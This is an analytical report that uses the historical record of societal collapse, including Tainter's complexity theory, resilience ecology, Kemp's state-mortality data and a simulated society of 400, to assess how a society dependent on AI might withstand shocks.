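# What past collapses teach about the resilience of a society that depends on AI

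## What collapse, resilience and dependence on AI mean

Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of the political and social complexity that a society had built up. The Western Roman Empire, the cities of the Indus Valley and many smaller societies collapsed in this sense, and archaeologists and historians have proposed many explanations. Governments, utilities and firms now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing part of their work, on top of decades of older automation. The explanations of past collapses can help in judging how such a society would withstand a serious shock, because they suggest weaknesses to check for. Much of the disagreement about past collapses is over what the terms mean, so this section defines them first.

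### Collapse

The usual starting point is the definition in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988), which counts a society as collapsed when it rapidly loses a significant part of an established level of sociopolitical complexity. "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. "Rapidly" means within a few decades. Tainter classes milder or slower losses as weakness or decline. The signs of collapse include less specialised work, weaker central control, less trade, less exchange of information and a smaller territory under one government. The end of Charlemagne's empire does not count as a collapse, because the empire had not lasted long enough to be established. Tainter also sets the loss of the British, French and Spanish overseas empires apart from most of the ancient cases, because the governments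 at home carried on.

Nothing in this definition requires mass death. Egypt's Old Kingdom, the state that built the great pyramids, shows why it helps to keep the two apart. Tainter dates its end to 2181 BC and describes what followed as anarchy, with recurring famine and falling life expectancy. Later research is a good deal less bleak. As Lawler (2015), in *Did Egypt's Old Kingdom Die—or Simply Fade Away?*, reports, the best-known account of the chaos survives only in a version about 800 years younger than the events. The archaeologist Corinne Duhig examined skeletons from the period and found no signs of famine and no rise in violent death. In Upper Egypt, towns such as Tell Edfu and Dendera grew. Commoners' tombs became more numerous and richer, according to Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, an essay on how ordinary people fared when empires fell. Central government broke up, and most Egyptians,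 as far as bones and towns can show, went on living. (The evidence is much thinner for Lower Egypt, where a change in the Nile's flood would have hit harder.)

Some Egyptologists don't want to call the end of the Old Kingdom a "collapse". In their view, power passed gradually from the capital to provincial officials, who could respond to a bad harvest faster than a distant king could. If they are right, the change was too slow to meet Tainter's definition of collapse.

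Collapse does harm people. Tainter finds that population typically falls fast, in the countryside as well as the towns. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to deaths, because most methods for estimating ancient populations cannot distinguish people who died from people who left. Kemp points to the Syrian civil war, which killed around 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million. The city of Rome shrank from about a million inhabitants to about 30,000, and many people left after the free grain stopped coming.

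Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, propose a serious alternative to Tainter's definition. They object that a loss of complexity is not obviously bad, since the end of the colonial empires was one and most people would celebrate it. They would reserve "collapse" for a hard-to-reverse loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. This is closer to what a planner wants to prevent, but Tainter's definition is easier to apply to the past, because archaeologists can date an abandoned palace more readily than they can measure hunger. It also leaves open whether people suffered. This report therefore uses "collapse" in Tainter's sense and treats basic needs separately, as essential functions. Steel and colleagues list water, food and security as the minimum and allow additions, such as new medicines. In a modern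 country the list should also include electricity, communications and payments, since water and food reach few people without them.

Most of the AI now in offices and control rooms is only a few years old, so it is not yet "established" in the sense that Tainter's definition of collapse requires. If a country lost all of it tomorrow and went back to the administration it had in 2020, it would not have collapsed by that definition, even if the loss caused hardship. It would collapse only if older institutions also failed because they had come to depend on AI and could no longer return to working without it.

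### Complexity, resilience and adaptive capacity

Tainter uses "complexity" to cover the size of a society, the number and distinctness of its parts, the variety of specialised roles and the means of holding all this together. Hunter-gatherer societies have no more than a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. Tainter's *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, a selection from the same book, claims that more complex societies need more resources per person to maintain. AI adds complexity in some places, through data centres, suppliers and auditors, and may remove it in others, such as a department that needs fewer layers of clerks.

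Complex societies also tend to consist of units that could once stand alone, such as villages or small states, and after a collapse they often break up into those units. People can fall back on the units only if they can still function independently. For example, a town hall that used to keep its registers on paper can return to doing so only while someone there still knows how.

Resilience is the ability to withstand a shock, recover from it and keep essential functions going without becoming a fundamentally different system. That last condition comes from ecology. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (2004), Walker, Holling and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. They reject speed of recovery as a measure of resilience.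 A system can recover quickly from every small shock and still be close to a threshold beyond which it does not recover.

One of their examples is a lake. Many lakes tend to stay in one of two conditions, either clear or turbid with blooms of toxic algae. As farmers spread fertiliser and manure, phosphorus builds up in the surrounding soil and the lake stays clear in a narrower range of circumstances, even though the water can look the same. A disturbance that the lake would once have absorbed is then enough to make it turbid. An office that relies on AI could lose resilience in a similar way, answering as many letters as ever while the people who know how to answer them unaided retire one by one.

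Carpenter, Walker and Anderies (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, insist that anyone assessing resilience must first name the system and the disturbance. The question "Is this country resilient?" is therefore too vague to answer until it is narrowed, for example to whether hospitals could keep treating patients if the largest AI supplier were offline for a week. The choice of system can reverse the verdict. When the Somali state collapsed in 1991, conflict increased, but by Kemp's account almost every indicator of the quality of life improved, and by more than in stable neighbouring countries. The government had almost no resilience, while the population evidently had some. Walker and colleagues also note that resilience is not always desirable, since a bad arrangement can be very hard to change.

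Adaptive capacity is the ability to change rules, habits and structures in response to a new threat. Carpenter and colleagues tie it to mechanisms for learning and novelty, including institutions that allow experimentation. In southeastern Zimbabwe, after decades of cattle ranching had degraded the land, a severe drought in the early 1980s led the owners of many separate ranches to combine them into a few wildlife conservancies. They removed the livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. Walker and colleagues use a separate term, transformability, for change this deep, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. For a society under threat, keeping everything as it was may be the wrong aim.

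### What counts as dependence on AI

Automation is much older than today's AI. A control system in a waterworks opens a valve when the pressure passes a limit that an engineer chose, and payroll software applies rules that a programmer wrote. A society can be helpless without such systems and still not depend on AI. Today's AI systems learn from large amounts of data, and they do at least three jobs. Some advise a person, who then decides, some write the code of ordinary software, and some carry out a task through a series of steps without a person approving each one.

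The jobs overlap in practice. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it.

A service or a society is AI-dependent if it could not keep its essential functions at an acceptable level without its AI systems. An assessor can test this on paper by supposing that the AI is gone for an hour, a week and then a year, while electricity, staff and ordinary software remain, and listing which essential functions would stop. The assessor has to define the "acceptable level" beforehand, because otherwise someone could call any result acceptable. The result also depends on whether the test removes one supplier's AI systems or every supplier's.

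If an ambulance service's AI only suggests which crew to send, losing it for an hour means that a dispatcher with a map chooses more slowly. If the AI sends the crews itself and no dispatcher is on shift, calls go unanswered within minutes. In a week-long outage, two people who remember the old way of working can cover a night but not all seven days. Software that an AI wrote keeps running after the AI has gone, so an absence of an hour or a week may do no harm. A year's absence is more dangerous, because the dispatch program will eventually need a security fix or have to work with a new telephone network, and the service will fail if nobody on the staff understands the program.

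Results can worsen or improve as the period gets longer. A service that broke down in the first week may be running again by the twelfth month, because a year is long enough to hire and train dispatchers. The assessor should record when a function stops, which reflects how well it withstood the shock, and when it comes back, which depends heavily on adaptive capacity.

Istanbul went through something like this test in 1918, when the Turkish government ceased to function. Tainter quotes the historian Stanley Casson, who was there. After about three weeks the electricity was intermittent, abandoned trams littered the streets, there were no trains, the water was unsafe, corpses lay at street corners and much of the police force had turned to blackmail. This is one man's account of a city at the end of a lost war, where other things were missing besides the officials. Even so, it shows how many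 services needed an administration that most residents would seldom have thought about.

### How far dependence had gone by late 2026

The best-known figures count users. In early December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT, its AI assistant, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, the Chinese technology site DoNews's summary of a Bloomberg story. OpenAI had reported 900 million in February. These figures measure use rather than dependence, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as a clinic that cannot book a patient without the system.

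What people use AI for is a little more informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. This still doesn't show dependence, because a person may delegate an important task that they are able to do alone.

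AI's share of the work is easiest to count in software. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explains that this figure is a share of code, and that some readers mistook it for the share of the company's engineers who had handed their work to AI agents. The figure doesn't measure dependence either, because it doesn't show how much the engineers could do without Claude.

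Anthropic came near to answering that question in its risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Taken at face value, this means the research would keep more than half its present speed without AI, even though AI writes most of the company's code. The estimate probably understates how much a sudden loss of AI would slow the work, because the engineers would also be left with a large body of code they had not written.

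Anthropic is among the heaviest users of AI, and its research is not an essential function of any society. None of these numbers can replace the removal test for water, hospitals or tax collection. They are strong evidence of how widely people use AI, but only weak evidence of what would stop without it.

### Four patterns and two claims

Writers on past collapses return again and again to four patterns that might apply to an AI-dependent society:

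1. Costly complexity: each new institution or control brings less benefit than the one before, until upkeep uses up the reserves (this is Tainter's own theory).
2. Reliance on a few centres and specialists: the loss of one of them stops services in many other places, as may have happened with the palaces of Bronze Age Greece.
3. Lost skills: so few people hold a craft or a body of knowledge that it disappears with them, or with the institution that paid them.
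4. Leaders who do not respond: the rulers never learn of the trouble, or they learn of it and fail to act.

Finding one of these patterns in a modern country is not enough to predict that it will collapse. In *Theories and Models*, a survey of explanations for collapse, Roman (2023) argues that several standard explanations are incomplete. Mismanagement by elites and class conflict are present throughout a society's life, so they cannot by themselves explain why it fell when it did. Saying that a society failed to adapt leaves open what prevented it from adapting. Roman suggests tracing how the factors affect one another. A pattern therefore counts for much more when an assessor can see how it could lead to the loss of an essential function.

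Two competing claims about AI apply to all four patterns. The first is that AI makes a society brittle, because it concentrates work in a few suppliers, lets human skills lapse and adds systems that few people understand. The second is that AI helps a society adapt, because it can spot trouble early, supply expertise where specialists are scarce and speed up repairs. The claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about failures of the AI itself, while the second is mostly about a flood, an epidemic or a war during which the AI keeps running. The hard case is a shock that disables the AI along with other systems.

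## Testing whether a past collapse is a fair comparison

An assessor can test whether a past collapse is a fair comparison for an AI-dependent society by asking whether a particular mechanism could operate in both. The societies don't need to be alike as a whole, which matters because a Maya city and a modern country have very little in common. Middleton (2008), in *The collapse of palatial society in LBA Greece and the postpalatial period*, drew on the Hittites, the Maya and the Western Roman Empire to understand the palace states of Late Bronze Age Greece, most of which were far smaller than Rome. He compared relationships, such as the one between a central ruler and local powers, without claiming that all these societies fell for the same reasons. He argued that a problem found in such different places is probably a common one.

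### A procedure, worked through once

The test has four steps:

1. Name the mechanism that historians propose for the past case, and say what exactly collapsed.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check which of those conditions hold today, in the service or society under assessment.
4. Look for cases in which the conditions held and no collapse followed.

People tend to skip the last step, and without it they can mistake a feature common to all societies for a cause of collapse. Having tax collectors, for example, can't explain why some empires fell, because the empires that survived had them too.

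In an essay for the magazine Aeon, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, makes a version of the claim that interconnected societies fall together. His examples include the Bronze Age Mediterranean and modern finance. Interconnection alone does not explain a collapse, because links can carry help as well as trouble. Kemp accepts that links between banks act as a buffer at first and become dangerous only past some tipping point. Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, describes a more specific mechanism. When one place specialises in goods for another, and its ruler needs the income to stay in power, the ruler may fall if the customers stop buying. In that case the government collapses, but the population may carry on.

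This mechanism needs at least two conditions. The place must get something essential from its partner, and its stocks must run out before it can find another source. Whether these conditions hold today depends on the service, so counting a country's connections would not show whether either is met. A hospital that sends its scans to an AI system abroad meets the first condition if it cannot treat patients safely without the results. It does not meet the second if a radiologist is on call or another supplier can take over within hours.

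Some of the counter-cases are Maya. According to the archaeologist Lucero, whose account Middleton's thesis summarises, great royal centres such as Tikal lost their kings and most of their people. Secondary centres with close ties to them had also largely emptied by the ninth or tenth century. But other secondary centres asserted their independence and even prospered, and the smallest centres tended to survive. Lucero argues that drought undermined kings who controlled the reservoirs. That is open to dispute, since drier areas farther north seem to have flourished during the supposed drought, but survival was uneven whatever the cause. In Greece, too, the regions without palaces did not collapse when the palaces did.

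So the claim is false as it stands, but a narrower version still holds: a place is likely to fall with its partners when they supply something essential that it cannot replace in time. Even this is hard to confirm from ancient evidence. Middleton warns that it is hard to tell how much the parts of an ancient trading system depended on one another. Inferring that dependence from the collapse makes the argument circular. A modern assessor can get more direct evidence, for example by asking a hospital what it has in reserve.

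### Which way the differences cut

Many comparisons with ancient collapses fail because much has changed since then. Some of the changes make modern societies safer, some leave them more exposed, and several do both.

In premodern states most people farmed, so when a Maya royal centre emptied, households in the surrounding country could often go on growing food much as before. Few people in a rich country today could feed themselves for a season, so a failure of shops, transport, fuel and payments would hurt far more of them and be more likely to cause starvation. But a peasant family depended on the local harvest. Ancient societies protected themselves by growing a mix of crops, storing grain and importing food, as Middleton notes. Modern countries can store and import far more, so a drought is less likely to starve them.

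Kemp argues in the Aeon essay that people now depend more than ever on the infrastructure of the state. Kemp's example is the blackout of July 1977, when New York City lost nearly all its electricity. Arson and other crime surged, 550 police officers were injured, and the police arrested 4,500 looters. Kemp suggests that if the electricity had failed in 1877, most citizens probably would not have noticed.

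The 1877 half of the comparison is hypothetical and true almost by definition, since the city had no electricity network to lose. The comparison does show that people can come to rely completely on a service within a century of living without it. It is much weaker evidence that losing the service brings disorder. Kemp attributes the trouble partly to the financial downturn of the 1970s, and there was little looting when New York lost power again in 2003, although the city depended on electricity at least as much. Since something besides dependence affected how people behaved, an assessor predicting what would happen if a city's AI systems failed should also consider what condition the city would be in at the time.

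Past collapses were also regional, so traders could still come from elsewhere and people could move away. Kemp holds that a collapse today would be global, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. That may be right for a nuclear war, but many failures would stop at a border or a city limit, and the unaffected area would be larger and richer than in any past collapse. Detroit's population fell from nearly two million in the 1950s to about 714,000 some sixty years later, mostly because people moved to where they could earn a living. But if neighbouring countries all buy their AI from one supplier, a fault at that supplier would disable them all at once, leaving them unable to help each other.

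Technical knowledge now exists in so many copies that it is hard to imagine losing it the way Greece lost writing along with its palaces. But much of it is useless without electricity and a working computer, so the copies protect against permanent loss but are little help to an engineer who needs a manual during a blackout. Each person also knows only a small part of it. Kemp remarks that people in industrial societies don't know how a zip works, and that groups and institutions increasingly hold what individuals used to know.

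The biggest problem with the comparison may be speed. According to the accounts reviewed in Middleton's thesis, the end of the Western Roman Empire took about a century and the Maya collapses took about two. A software fault can stop a service everywhere within minutes, and a fix can spread as fast if the network is still running and somebody understands the fault. Ancient populations often had a generation or more to move, change crops or find a new patron, while a city in an outage has only until its batteries and water tanks run out. Past collapses are therefore a poor guide to outages. They should be a better guide to the weaknesses that build up beforehand, because it still takes years for a government to run down its reserves or for a workforce to lose its skills.

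Maya kings claimed to secure the harvest through ritual, so when a harvest failed, people tended to ask who was to blame rather than what had gone wrong. A modern government can usually use science to find the cause of a problem, insurers can spread the cost, and other countries can send food and engineers. But insurance and aid work best when trouble strikes one place at a time. An insurer that has to pay all its customers in the same week may fail, and a donor country with the same problem has little to spare.

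Modern weapons also make collapse more dangerous, because no ancient state could leave behind anything comparable to a nuclear arsenal. When the Soviet Union fell, it had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Kemp points out that not all of this has stayed under control. Nobody has used one of those warheads, but this is a single case and gives little reason to be confident about another collapse.

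### Kemp's sample of fallen states

Collecting as many fallen states as possible and looking for regularities is faster than working through one mechanism at a time. Kemp did this for the book *Goliath's Curse*. Carrington (2025), in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, reports that the book covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, while Wismayer, in *Humanity’s Endgame*, gives the figure as 300 states. The underlying dataset, described in Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, lists start and end dates for over 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BCE to 2021.

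Kemp uses "Goliath" to mean a society built out of hierarchies that rest on violence, such as ruler over subject and master over slave. Kemp argues that Goliaths grow where rulers can see, steal and store resources (above all grain), where a small group can monopolise the best weapons, and where people cannot easily leave.

States seem to become more vulnerable as they age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which Kemp co-wrote, applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rises over the first 200 years and then levels off. The risk at each age is the number of states that ended at that age divided by the number that had lasted that long. An earlier study of 42 empires had found a constant risk. If the risk were a constant *h* per year, the share of states still standing after *t* years would be e^(−*ht*),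 and a 200-year-old state would be no more likely to end in the next year than a 20-year-old one.

A second database, Seshat, which covers 291 polities according to the website Resilience, gave similar results. Seshat is not a fully independent check, because Kemp used it as one of the sources for MOROS.

A bigger difficulty is that MOROS counts endings that aren't collapses. Its dates mark points at which, by rough expert agreement, a state's form, function or sovereignty changed significantly. Rome's passage from republic to empire can count, and so can a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, though neither is a collapse in Tainter's sense. The dataset also omits some of the most famous collapses, because Kemp excluded city-states and 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, among them the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). Kemp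 calls the dataset provisional and lists separating real collapses from changes of elite among the next steps. For now, the sample is evidence of how long governments last rather than how often societies collapse.

Kemp also finds that inequality tends to rise before a collapse. Wismayer recounts the example of Çatalhöyük, a settlement of mud-brick houses that arose about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. The houses were similar in size for about a thousand years. Then their sizes diverged, and economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later, the inhabitants had gone. Kemp sees similar signs elsewhere, including richer graves and more monuments, and argues that elites intent on keeping power mishandle droughts or revolts when they come.

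The dataset, as Kemp described it in 2024, recorded dates but not causes, so this finding must rest on individual cases rather than on all 440 states. The fourth step of the procedure is also a problem for it. Roman's objection to class conflict as an explanation applies to inequality too, if these states were hierarchies throughout, as the term "Goliath" implies. A sharp rise in inequality might explain the timing of a collapse, but showing that would require counting the sharp rises that were not followed by collapse.

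The third finding is that collapse often helped ordinary people. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, according to Wismayer, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been had earlier trends continued, and people around the Mediterranean grew taller again only after Rome's decline. Kemp's explanation is that collapse could free people from taxes and forced labour. The historian Ward-Perkins, whose work Middleton's thesis summarises, used different evidence and came to a much darker view. Under the empire even farm sheds in Italy had tiled roofs, and by the fifth and sixth centuries only a few elite buildings did. In Britain and Spain, potters no longer produced on a large scale. Both can be right, since bones and roof tiles measure different things. (Height is also a doubtful measure of freedom, because disease stunts growth and spreads faster in crowded towns.)

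Even the collapses that helped people helped only those who had land to work and a ruler who took more than he gave. City residents who get their water, medicines and wages through public systems do not meet those conditions, and Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be a relief.

### What the record leaves out

The historical record largely preserves the experience of those who had most to lose, because stone palaces outlast wooden huts and most writers before the invention of printing were officials or aristocrats. Kemp is aware that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the record, according to *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Peace Magazine's review of his book. Gaps in the record can also make survivors look like casualties. Lucero suggests that many Maya families went back to building houses without raised platforms. Archaeologists can hardly detect such houses,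 so a countryside that looks empty may have been full of people.

Researchers' choices about what to study may bias the record of past collapses. Grist's *Did climate change cause societies to collapse?* reports on a review of 168 studies of the Little Ice Age in Europe, a cold period that lasted for centuries. Of these, 77% emphasised catastrophe and only 10% focused on resilience. A gap that wide is reason to suspect bias, though not proof, since the period may really have been dreadful. Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, finds that apocalyptic accounts have become less acceptable in the field. Sharratt (2023), who reviewed research on the aftermath of collapses in the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts such accounts but warns that too much stress on continuity hides how varied the aftermaths were.

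All this makes it hard to find cases in which the conditions for collapse held but no collapse followed. Societies that got through a drought left no ruined capital to explain, so researchers have had less reason to study them. If an assessor finds few such societies in the literature, that may reflect what researchers chose to study more than how often societies survive droughts.

Middleton's thesis dismisses the possibility of a general theory of collapse, and his later book, *Understanding Collapse* (2017), offers no single explanatory model. In *Complexities of Collapse*, Anderson (2020) suggested that "NOT Understanding Collapse" would have been a better title, and meant it kindly, because the book's purpose is to refute simplistic explanations. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020) argue in *Demystifying Collapse* that the word "collapse" often dramatises events and pushes the people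 involved into the background.

These objections are strong against any general law of collapse. They are weaker against the procedure above, which requires only a mechanism that operated in at least one society and whose conditions we can check. Middleton himself reasons from one society to another in much this way. The objections do mean that burdensome complexity, reliance on a few centres, lost skills and unresponsive leaders are possible mechanisms that need testing, however familiar they are.

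### Weak points, not dates

Jem Bendell and a co-author argue in *Inspirational Collapses?* (Resilience, 2026) that history is unsuitable for forecasting and better used to study how societies softened a collapse. One of their examples is the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman world, after it lost much of its territory in the seventh century. Towns shrank and less money circulated. By their account, the government gave soldiers land and had them defend their own districts instead of trying to rebuild a large central army. Law, language and administrative memory lasted for centuries.

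They say they are not historians and did not survey past civilisations methodically, and they leave open how far the Byzantine change was deliberate. Gaps in the record affect success stories as much as disasters. But one well-documented success is enough to show that an arrangement can work, while forecasting a collapse requires knowing what share of societies in a given condition collapsed.

Nobody has that second number for any of the four patterns, and no past society depended on AI, so we cannot calculate a probability. Dates are even harder to predict. Kemp told Carrington that "we can't put a date on Doomsday", and also called self-termination the most likely outcome. He is right about the date, but his claim about self-termination is a personal judgement that the ages of 440 states cannot support. Scheffer was more modest in a University of Exeter statement, saying that modern societies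 should not expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones.

Past collapses can suggest where to look for weak points. The Maya pattern, for example, suggests that a hospital will fail along with its AI supplier if it has no other way to read scans in time to prevent harm to patients. The hospital can test this in an afternoon by running a drill with the service switched off, and the result will be valid even if the account of the Maya collapse is wrong.

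## Working out whether AI makes added complexity pay

A drill can show within hours whether a hospital depends on one supplier, but not whether ten years of new systems, rules and specialists have been worth the resources they took. Working that out takes longer, and requires a theory of how added complexity stops being worthwhile and figures to test it with. Tainter supplied the theory in 1988. The figures for AI date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and the best of them are about software.

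### Tainter's theory and the Roman case

Tainter argues that societies become complex by solving problems. When a drought or a hostile neighbour appears, the government adds something such as an irrigation office or a standing army. The addition usually helps, but it also costs money every year from then on, including the years when no drought or enemy comes.

People tend to choose the easy and productive solutions first, so later additions bring less benefit for the same resources. Economists call the benefit of the latest addition its marginal return, and it can fall for a long time while the total benefit is still rising. One of Tainter's examples, repeated in an anonymous review in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, is a Soviet estimate of how much schooling improved workers' skills. The first two years raised skills by an average of 14.5% a year, the third by 8%, and the fourth to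 sixth by only 4–5% a year, though even the sixth year may have been worth its cost.

A society is in danger when maintaining its existing complexity has used up its reserves and adding more hardly helps. A shock it could once have absorbed then requires more spending than the population can bear. Peasants and provinces find that they lose little by breaking away, and the state collapses.

Rome solved problems by conquest. Seizing a rich neighbour brought in its wealth only once, but Rome then had to govern and defend the new province for centuries. Spain and Macedonia cost more to run than they paid in. Cicero complained in 66 BC that only Asia, a province in what is now western Turkey, yielded a surplus, though he was probably exaggerating. Once Rome ran out of rich neighbours, its emperors paid the army by putting less silver in the coins. Taxes were high, and peasants fled the land. The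 Western Empire finally fell to peoples it could have handled when it was less short of money.

The reviewer thinks the crux is why Rome didn't just stop adding complexity, and complains that Tainter scatters the answer across the book. A farmer can abandon the least productive field. Governments find it harder to cut back, because people come to expect whatever they already receive, and because every tax leads some people to avoid it, and officials are then needed to catch them. If that is right, the trouble lies less in adding complexity than in being unable to remove it.

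### Two objections

Nobody has a good way of measuring complexity in Tainter's broad sense. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) is sympathetic to Tainter but admits that evidence on how complexity changes over time is scarce. It cites a count of US administrative regulations, which grew by about 2,500 pages a year from 1950 to 2000. The count is little help in judging returns, though, because a page of rules may save more trouble than it causes. Without separate measures of complexity's burdens and benefits, the theory can explain any collapse after the fact by taking the collapse itself as proof that the burdens were too great.

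Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, accept Tainter's curve but tie it to the depletion of resources. Between the first and third centuries AD the denarius, Rome's silver coin, lost much of its silver. Tainter reads this as a sign that the court and the bureaucracy had become too expensive. Bardi and colleagues point out that the 1988 book never mentions the depletion of the gold and silver mines in Spain, which could also have left emperors short of metal. (They concede that the surviving data do not prove depletion.)

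Their simplest model has two quantities, a stock of natural resources and an economy that grows by consuming it. It has no separate bureaucracy, yet when they plot production against the size of the economy, the curve bends over much as Tainter's does. They get similar curves for American whaling from 1820 to 1880 and for Japanese fishing. This complicates Tainter's explanation, because whalers had no imperial administration to support. Depleting a resource can produce a curve of this shape, so finding one in Rome does not show that officials were the cause.

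The two explanations call for different remedies. Cheaper administration will help if officials cost too much, but it will help much less if the mines are empty, and in the model, cutting the bureaucracy during the decline does not restore production to its earlier level. An assessor should therefore first ask whether a service is getting more expensive because of its own overheads or because of what it has to buy, such as fuel or water.

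### A model society of 400

Schunck and colleagues turned Tainter's theory into a simulation whose main curve anyone can check with a calculator. The neatest form of the equation is in the preprint of the same title, by Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021). The society has N = 400 members, best thought of as family lines. All of them start as labourers, and random links join some of them to each other. In each time step they produce

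E = R(N_L + N_C^φ)

Here R is the state of the resource, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally much lower, to represent a bad harvest or an invasion. N_L is the number of labourers working on their own, and N_C is the number linked to at least one administrator. The exponent φ (phi) is greater than 1 and sets how much coordination helps. Administrators produce nothing. The society needs one unit per member, or 400 in all. Whenever it produces less, it turns one more labourer into an administrator. In the basic version, this change is permanent.

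Small changes in φ have a large effect on output. A coordinated group of 300 produces 399 units at φ = 1.05 and about 838 at φ = 1.18.

To see the curve without the chance events, hold R at 1 and give every pair of members a 5% chance of a link. With A administrators, a labourer has no link to any of them with probability 0.95^A. So N_L is about (400 − A) × 0.95^A, and N_C is the rest of the 400 − A labourers. With 40 administrators, 0.95^40 is about 0.129, which leaves 46.3 labourers on their own and 313.7 coordinated ones, and output is 46.3 + 313.7^1.05, or about 464. The same sum for other numbers gives:

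| Administrators | Output at φ = 1.05 | Output at φ = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 435 | 622 |
| 20 | 457 | 792 |
| 30 | 465 | 886 |
| 40 | 464 | 929 |
| 50 | 458 | 941 |
| 100 | 398 | 833 |
| 240 | 206 | 399 |

At φ = 1.05, the first ten administrators add 35 units of output, the next ten add 22 and the next ten add 8. Output peaks at 466 with 34 administrators. With about 100, it is back to its starting level of 400, and a quarter of the society produces nothing. At φ = 1.18, the peak is twice as high, and output does not fall back to 400 until there are about 240 administrators.

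Past that point the society cannot meet its needs even in the best year. It falls short at every time step and adds an administrator each time, which makes the next shortfall worse. The more often the society falls short beforehand, the sooner it reaches that point. At the φ = 1.05 peak, it falls short whenever R drops below 0.86, about one step in ten. At the φ = 1.18 peak, it falls short only when R drops below 0.43, about once in 370,000 steps. In this model, better coordination can postpone collapse almost indefinitely, but it does not rule it out.

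Schunck and colleagues also let members switch between producing and administering at random. If each member switches with a probability of at least 1/N per step (here 1 in 400), administrators no longer take over completely. But random switching also pushes the two groups towards equal size, so at a probability of 0.02 slightly more than half the members are administrators and output is about half of what the society needs. At 0.00275, just above the threshold, the approximation leaves some 18 labourers producing about 5% of the need. Switching rates well below the threshold can make the collapse come sooner. In the model, a society survives until output reaches zero, but a society that meets only half its needs has already lost essential functions. The result therefore supports letting people return to productive work when there are too many administrators, but gives little support for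 reshuffling them at random.

The 2024 version uses a different equation, E = R(N_L^a + cN_C^b), with a and b below 1, but produces the same rise and fall, so the pattern does not depend on the exact role of φ. In that version Schunck and colleagues concede that the one-way promotion of administrators builds collapse into the basic model. They also cite a simulation by Guzmán and colleagues in which collapse became less likely as societies grew more complex, partly because the warrior class could not outgrow the food supply. Their model shows that Tainter's reasoning is consistent, but it is no evidence that real societies behave this way. It also leaves out depletion, so it does not address the argument of Bardi and colleagues.

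### Four claims about AI

The model does not include AI, but it can help separate four claims that are easy to confuse. The following reading is an interpretation that Schunck and colleagues did not propose.

Suppose first that AI raises φ by making coordination more productive, for example by getting the right information to each worker sooner. Increasing φ from 1.05 to 1.18 doubles the curve's peak and moves the break-even point from about 100 administrators to about 240, but the curve still eventually turns down.

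A different claim is that AI replaces administrators, so coordination no longer takes people away from production. If the replacements used no labour or other resources, all 400 members could go on producing. Output would rise towards 400^1.05, or about 540, and would not fall however many coordinators the society added.

AI does cost something, however, and some people see it mainly as a new layer to support, with its data centres, electricity, auditors and staff who check its work. If each AI coordinator used half a unit of output, the society would be back at 400 once it had about 280 of them. Those who expect AI to save on administration and those who expect it to add more therefore disagree about the full cost of a unit of coordination and how many units people will end up buying.

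The last claim is that AI makes it easy to remove rules and layers that are no longer worth keeping. In the model, a society that could send every administrator after the 34th back to work would stay at 466 in a normal year. This is the only one of the four claims that addresses the one-way promotion of workers to administrators, which causes the collapse in the model.

### More code, a few more releases

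Software is the most advanced use of generative AI to date, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures its effects on both the code developers write and the software people use. The study draws on records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and repeats the analysis on non-AI tools as a check. With all the tools up to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can use). Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

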